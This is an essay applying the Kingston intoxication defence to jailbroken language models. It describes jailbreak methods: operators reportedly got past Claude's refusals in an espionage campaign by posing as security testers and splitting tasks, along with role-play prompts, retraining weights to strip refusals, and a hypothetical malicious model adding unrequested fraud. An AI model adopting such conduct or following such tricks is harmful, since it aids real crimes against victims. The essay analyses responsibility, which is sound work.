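Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a true character underneath the assistant. Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author who can write many characters, of whom the assistant is one. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. On this view, a jailbreak that displaces the assistant reveals only another of the characters the model can write.

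Distinguishing a model from the characters it generates lets us discuss a character's intent without ascribing it to the whole system. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to discuss the beliefs and goals of a character in a story, but risky to discuss those of the model that generates the story. A villain produced by a jailbreak may intend harm in the way Iago does, but that doesn't show that the model intended harm before the jailbreak, just as Iago's intent doesn't show that Shakespeare intended harm.

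The reply explains why personas are so easy to move in both directions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become malicious through training on insecure code and almost eliminated its misalignment by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. It would be somewhat surprising for so little training to work if malice were the model's true nature and good behaviour a mask, though the training might have restored good behaviour without removing an underlying aim.

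The role-play view has limits. Calling the conduct role-play doesn't make it less serious, because the pensioner loses real money, whereas Iago harms only other characters. The view also doesn't rule out agency outside the characters. Marks and colleagues contrast the masked shoggoth with an "operating system" view, on which the model merely simulates the assistant and has no ends of its own, and they leave open which is right. Finally, the characters don't all have the same status. Developers trained one to appear by default, and it appears in most conversations. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models to this character only loosely, but it is still the best guide to what a model will usually do.

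Marks and colleagues also come close to the Kingston comparison. They doubt that a machine-found string of meaningless characters suggests a more compliant assistant, and think it instead exploits a fault in the underlying model, which keeps portraying the assistant, but badly. They liken this to changing a character's behavior by "intoxicating the story's author".

In Kingston, the man who drank the drugged coffee also committed the assault, so it made sense to ask whether the drug had released something in him. In this comparison, the author is drunk but the character misbehaves. If a drunk novelist has a gentle doctor strangle someone, we learn that the novelist lost control of the book, not that the doctor had been violent all along.

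### What each account predicts

The evidence differs from one type of jailbreak to another, and some predictions have had no direct test.

| What the jailbreak does | What we should then find | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a restraint | The request still registers as harmful, refusal weakens, and the model adds no harm that nobody requested | Partly tested. Machine-found strings left harmfulness scores positive in nearly all cases in three small models. GPT-4o without safety training showed no general malice, but it was not a jailbroken model. |
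| Misleads the model about the facts | The request does not register as harmful, and the model refuses once it has the facts | Partly tested. Some persuasive rewordings lowered harmfulness scores. GPT-4 refused a translation after the user named the explosive, but Ward and colleagues give two explanations. |
| Changes the model's character | Activity moves away from the default assistant, the harm depends on the new character, and moving the activity back reduces it | Tested for persona jailbreaks, with good support. Lu and colleagues found all three effects in open models. |
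| Exposes an intent already there | The same unrequested harmful aim appears under different jailbreaks and for different users, with signs of it beforehand | Not directly tested. Models have done unrequested harm without a jailbreak, and features for malicious characters exist before harmful training, but neither shows a standing harmful aim that jailbreaks release. |

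## Applying the Kingston rule to a jailbroken model

As of 2026, no legal system appears to prosecute AI systems. A criminal defendant has to be a legal person, meaning one able to hold legal rights and duties, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system has that status yet. Huq writes in *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system in England either. In India, a High Court could quickly quash a case that police mistakenly opened against a chatbot, according to NDTV Profit's *The Algorithmic Alibi*.

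Prosecutors look for a person or a company to charge instead. After a fatal accident involving a self-driving Uber test car in 2018, they charged the human safety driver and found no basis for charging Uber, according to *Operational Agency* (2026). Japan Today's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* describes a Florida investigation into a campus shooting whose gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing. The state's attorney general said that if a person had given ChatGPT's answers, he would charge that person with homicide, but he is investigating ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and not the chatbot.

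When we ask whether a jailbroken model would be guilty under the Kingston rule, we are using the rule to think about fault, not predicting what a court would do. We also have to assume that a model can have an intent, at least in the thin sense that Ward and colleagues tried to test. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, make this assumption less strange by pointing out that legal intent has never simply described what went on in someone's mind. Courts routinely infer it, and sometimes attribute it to a party who never had it. Gervais and Nay would still attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it rather than put the system on trial.

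### Hallevy's infected machine

The comparison between intoxication and tampering with a machine is older than today's chatbots. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, asked whether an AI system infected by a computer virus could plead something like intoxication. He asked because he thought an AI system could itself be guilty of a crime if it did the prohibited act and had the mental element.

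He did not set a high standard for the mental element. On his later account, as Giannini explains in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a system is aware if it takes in information and builds a general picture from it. A robot guard does this when it challenges an intruder and checks the answer against its memory. A court could then presume intent if the system foresaw a result as very likely and acted anyway.

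In *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a 2015 review of one of Hallevy's books, Charney replied that AI was not yet advanced enough to have the awareness and volition Hallevy described. Language models have made that reply less secure, at least if we accept Hallevy's undemanding definitions. But if Charney is right about a particular system, the virus question doesn't arise for it, because a system that lacks the mental element has nothing to excuse.

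A virus changes the software, much as a drug changes a brain, whereas most jailbreaks are only text. The Kingston judgments therefore give different results for different jailbreaks. Lord Taylor would have acquitted a defendant who formed his intent only because someone else had secretly removed his inhibitions. Lord Mustill, whose view prevailed, would have convicted anyone who formed the intent.

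### A model told false facts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its model Claude to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

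Claude's safety training should have led it to refuse. The operators got round this by claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic describes the method as role-play, but it was the operators who pretended to be somebody else.

Suppose the operators had hired a human security tester and told him the same story. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that the main American computer crime statute includes an offence of intentionally or knowingly accessing a protected computer without authorisation. A tester who honestly believes that the owner has given permission doesn't know that he lacks it. Mustill and Taylor would both acquit him because the mental element is missing, and Taylor would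 not need his argument about lost inhibitions.

The tester's self-restraint is intact, and he would have refused the job if he had known the truth. He made a mistake about the facts, like a man who takes someone else's coat believing it is his own. A model that accepts the same story makes the same kind of mistake, so intoxication would be the wrong explanation for what happened to either of them.

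The law calls someone whom a criminal uses in this way an *innocent agent*. Kingston would have been one if Penn had asked him to take the boy a drink and had not told him it contained a sedative. The law would then treat Penn as if he had given the boy the drug himself. Hallevy applies this doctrine to AI in the first of his three models of liability, which *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability* (Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, 2022) sets out in detail. He compares the AI system to a child, a mentally incompetent person or anyone else who lacks a criminal state of mind, and holds the user or programmer liable for what it does.

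Gangesh Varma, an Indian lawyer interviewed by NDTV Profit, doubts that the doctrine applies so directly, because a chatbot has no legal personality and actively generates its answers. His first point may only mean that a model is a tool and not an agent, in which case the user is still responsible. Pagallo's *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto* quotes an earlier proposal along these lines, that police should not arrest a security robot that takes part in a bank robbery but should "perhaps" have it "impounded and auctioned". Varma's second point is more interesting, because an agent that works out for itself how to do a job has more chances to notice that something is wrong with the job.

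Claude had such chances, since some of its later work involved sorting stolen information by its value as intelligence, an odd request for a security test. A human tester who suspected the truth and carried on might be reckless, and if he deliberately avoided finding out, a court might treat him as having known. The work was divided up, so a Claude instance that saw only one small task had less reason to be suspicious, but Claude also kept track of operations over several days.

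Anthropic's report describes what the operators told Claude and what Claude did, but doesn't measure whether Claude's internal activity registered the harm. Chua and colleagues found with other jailbreaks that a model's internal activity can fail to register the harm in a request but still register it while the model writes the answer. The operators' false story makes this case much closer to mistake than to intoxication, but we can't tell how complete the mistake was.

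### A model given a role

Suppose a user asks a model to play a con artist and write an email in character, persuading a pensioner to transfer her savings. If the model treats the pensioner as fictional when she is real, it has made another mistake of fact. It is like an actor who stabs a colleague with what he believes is a stage knife, after somebody has swapped it for a real one.

If the model registers that the user means to send the email, it has made no such mistake. Mustill would then convict it, given our assumption about intent. If an actor playing a thief leaves the stage and takes a wallet from a man in the front row, he has stolen it, even if his role explains why he formed the intent to steal.

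It is harder to say what Taylor would do. Unlike a secret drug, the role is offered openly, in words, and a person can ordinarily turn down such an invitation. On Kingston's account, Penn drugged his coffee and also invited him to abuse the boy. The drug might have excused Kingston, but the invitation did not.

In a role-play jailbreak, the same sentences can both invite the model to behave badly and weaken its tendency to refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues found that in fictional settings the harm still registered at the request, but much more faintly where the reply began. Taylor would probably see an invitation and convict if he looked only at the words, but he would have some reason to acquit if he considered their effect on the model.

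### A model whose weights somebody has altered

Finally, suppose somebody downloads an open model, retrains it on a few hundred examples of complying with harmful requests, and asks it for the fraudulent email. This user changes what the model is disposed to do, as the mad scientist does with the electrode in Husak's example. He doesn't deceive the model or assign it a role, and there is no false claim for it to check. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, models retrained this way stopped refusing, but the harmfulness scores stayed almost unchanged.

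Taylor's argument fits this case well. He would acquit, since the model normally refused and formed its intent only because somebody else removed the restraint. Mustill would convict, because an intent produced by retraining is still an intent, just as a drugged intent is. He would convict even if the retraining had also given the model a malicious persona.

Unlike the effects of a drug, the retraining does not wear off. The person who alters a model can also publish the altered copy for strangers to download and use, so Penn's role might be split between two people who have never met. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam report a related criticism of Hallevy, that anyone may modify and redistribute open-source AI.

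The two judges clearly disagree only about the retrained model.

| What the user does | Nearest human case | Lord Taylor | Lord Mustill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the model false facts | A security tester whose client lied about having permission | Not guilty, because there was no intent to do wrong | Not guilty, because the mental element is missing |
| Gives the model a villain's role, for a real crime | An actor who steals a real wallet in character | Uncertain; the role is an invitation but also weakens refusal | Guilty |
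| Alters the weights | A man with a drug in his coffee or an electrode in his brain | Not guilty, because somebody else removed the restraint | Guilty, with less blame at sentencing |

### The user and the developer

The user plays the same role as Penn and usually supplies the criminal purpose as well, so he is at least as culpable. If the model is an innocent agent, the user commits the crime through it. Hallevy's first model of liability does not suit what he calls a *semi-innocent* agent, which might describe an AI model that registers the harm and goes ahead. If a human go-between knew what he was doing, a court could convict him and treat the instigator as an accomplice. An AI model can't be a defendant, so only the user can stand trial, but this doesn't show that only the user is at fault.

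Nobody in the Kingston case corresponds to the developer, whose position depends largely on what it could foresee. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) expects companies facing negligence claims to argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what their AI agents did. That argument is weak for jailbreaks in general, which every developer knows about, but stronger for a novel jailbreak or an unusual harm. Foreseeing a harm doesn't always make a developer liable. Huq takes an example from the Law Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, in which an autonomous robot injures a child. A developer that foresaw the risk may still not be negligent if it took all reasonable precautions. Written records could help either side. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) advises that a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to an accusation of recklessness.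 Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted in Japan Today, thinks the most compelling prosecution would rely on internal documents showing that a company recognised the risks and did not take them seriously enough. In California civil cases, a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, although it can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Measuring "it would not have done this otherwise"

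Kingston said that he would not have assaulted the boy without the drug. Nobody could check this, because nobody could repeat the situation without the drug. Researchers can run a very similar test on a model by giving it the same harmful request many times, with and without the jailbreak, and counting how often it complies.

Suppose a model complies in 1% of normal runs and 60% of jailbroken ones. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 jailbroken runs, 600 are harmful. About 10 of the same 1,000 would have been harmful without the jailbreak. If the jailbreak never prevents compliance, those 10 are among the 600, and the jailbreak was necessary for the other 590:

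share of harmful runs in which the jailbreak was necessary = (0.60 − 0.01) ÷ 0.60 = 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 98%

The assumption may be false, since a clumsy jailbreak can make a request look more suspicious. Some of the 10 would then fall outside the 600, and the share would be slightly higher. So 98% is the minimum on these figures, and it is the exact share if the assumption holds.

The share describes the harmful runs as a group, so we can't use it to tell which of them would have happened anyway. It also treats each run as a separate event, although a user can try more than once. If he sends the plain request 100 times and the attempts are independent, he has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so the jailbreak mostly saves him time.

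Measuring how often the model complies without the jailbreak largely addresses Mustill's worry about false claims, because nobody has to rely on the model's own account. If the model complied in 57% of normal runs, the jailbreak would have been necessary in only about 5% of the harmful runs, so the excuse would usually be false.

The same arithmetic shows that Taylor's rule would be generous, because he put the burden of proof on the Crown. If a model complied in 40% of normal runs and 60% of jailbroken ones, there would be a one-in-three chance that the jailbreak was necessary for any given harmful jailbroken run. That is surely enough for a reasonable doubt, so Taylor would have to acquit a model that often did the same thing without being jailbroken.

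None of this touches Mustill's point about intent. A high share shows what caused the conduct, and an intent can have a cause.

The share also doesn't show how much capacity for restraint the model had left, which matters more for moral blame. A slight push and an overwhelming one could both produce a share of 98%. A better test would give the jailbroken model a series of increasingly harmful requests. If it wrote junk email but refused to help with a bomb, its refusals would still depend to some extent on the reasons against complying. Even that result would be ambiguous, because developers may have trained it more thoroughly to refuse requests about bombs.

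### Where the comparison with Kingston fails

Being trained in by developers does not seem to make a model's restraint less its own than Kingston's was. People also learn restraint, from their parents and the prospect of prison among other things, and developers train in a model's compliance too. The training does matter to who is responsible for the restraint. Developers design it and offer it to the public, so they may be responsible if a model refuses too weakly, whereas nobody else was responsible for the quality of Kingston's self-control.

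More importantly, researchers can rerun identical copies of a model. Nobody could compare Kingston with men who shared his desires and had taken the same dose, but copies of a model make an almost perfect comparison possible. If 60% of them comply with the same jailbroken request, a copy that complied had no worse restraint than one that refused. Their responses differed only because models choose words partly at random. It would make little sense to blame one copy and praise the other, so any fault must lie in something they share.

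Kingston was sober when he stood trial. Even without remembering the assault, he could be ashamed of it, apologise to the boy and stay away from men like Penn. A jailbroken model can't respond in these ways afterwards, because its next conversation normally begins with the same parameters and no memory of the last one. Given the same input, it will tend to do the same thing again. A retrained copy doesn't even return to its earlier state unless somebody restores the old parameters.

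The largest difference arises after a finding of fault. Mustill could reject Kingston's defence with a fairly clear conscience because a judge could still give a shorter sentence to reflect reduced blame, which is impossible if there is nobody to sentence. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that AI systems do not yet have humanlike bodies or feelings that punishment could affect, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also finds it unclear what punishment would mean for an agent without a body. According to Legal Futures, the Law Commission has noted that somebody would have to create a way to sanction an AI system that committed an offence.

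*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) mentions proposals to "punish" robots by reprogramming them or, in extreme cases, destroying them. Giannini's survey includes a more detailed list from the legal scholar Ying Hu, who would treat rewriting a robot's moral algorithms as the equivalent of a hospital order, and keeping the robot out of use as the equivalent of prison. Hallevy thinks that retribution and deterrence are useless against robots, but that further training could rehabilitate them. Christina Mulligan, another scholar in the survey, defends punishing robots for the satisfaction it would give their victims, and would let a victim decide what happens to the machine. Deleting the copy that wrote the email might satisfy the pensioner, but any other copies would keep working.

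Abbott and Sarch (2019) accept that punishing AI could deter others and express society's disapproval. They still reject it because it would require radical legal changes and might be costly. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

Much of what these writers call punishment is repair, which does not need to be proportionate to blame. A developer has as much reason to fix a model that believes all liars as one that knowingly helps them. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic banned the operators' accounts and improved its methods of detecting such attacks without having to decide how far Claude was at fault. For decisions about repair, it is more useful to know what a jailbreak reveals about the model than how much the model is to blame.

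### What a jailbreak can count against

People who call a model safe or well aligned may mean that it behaves well in normal use, that it resists manipulation, or that it has no harmful motive. A successful jailbreak provides very different evidence about each claim.

A model's compliance rate under a jailbreak is usually weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use. In the invented example, the relevant figure is the 1% of normal runs in which the model complied. That rate might be bad enough by itself, since it would mean 10,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests, but the 60% rate under the jailbreak doesn't make it worse. The exception is a jailbreak that resembles something ordinary users do. Users are very unlikely to type a machine-found string of characters by accident, but novelists regularly ask for help with villains. If an innocent request for a story weakens a model's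 refusals as much as a deliberate role-play attack does, the weakness is part of the model's normal behaviour.

A jailbreak counts most directly against the claim that a model resists manipulation. One success disproves the claim that it *always* resists, and the success rate measures how often it fails to. But the remedy depends on how the jailbreak worked. The espionage campaign showed that operators could deceive Claude, as a con artist can deceive an honest and strong-willed person. Making Claude more likely to refuse would also make it less useful to real security testers, who send it similar requests. Checking users' claims and looking for patterns across many small tasks would help more. The attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

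When someone alters a model's weights, that counts against how well the developer protected them, or against its decision to publish them. It is hardly a failure by the model to resist, because no person could resist having his brain rewired.

The evidence about motive is weakest, because a merely obliging model and a secretly malicious one could both write the fraudulent email.

Harm that the user didn't request is more informative. Suppose a malicious model would add some in 30% of jailbroken runs, perhaps by slipping a second fraud into the email for its own purposes, and an obliging model would do so in only 1%. Seeing it once should multiply the odds of malice by 30. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would rise to 30 to 1,000, a probability of about 3%. If it happened again with a different user and an unrelated jailbreak, and the two results were independent, the odds would rise to 900 to 1,000, or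 about 47%. The test wouldn't work if the jailbreak asked the model to play a villain, because an obliging model might then add harm too.
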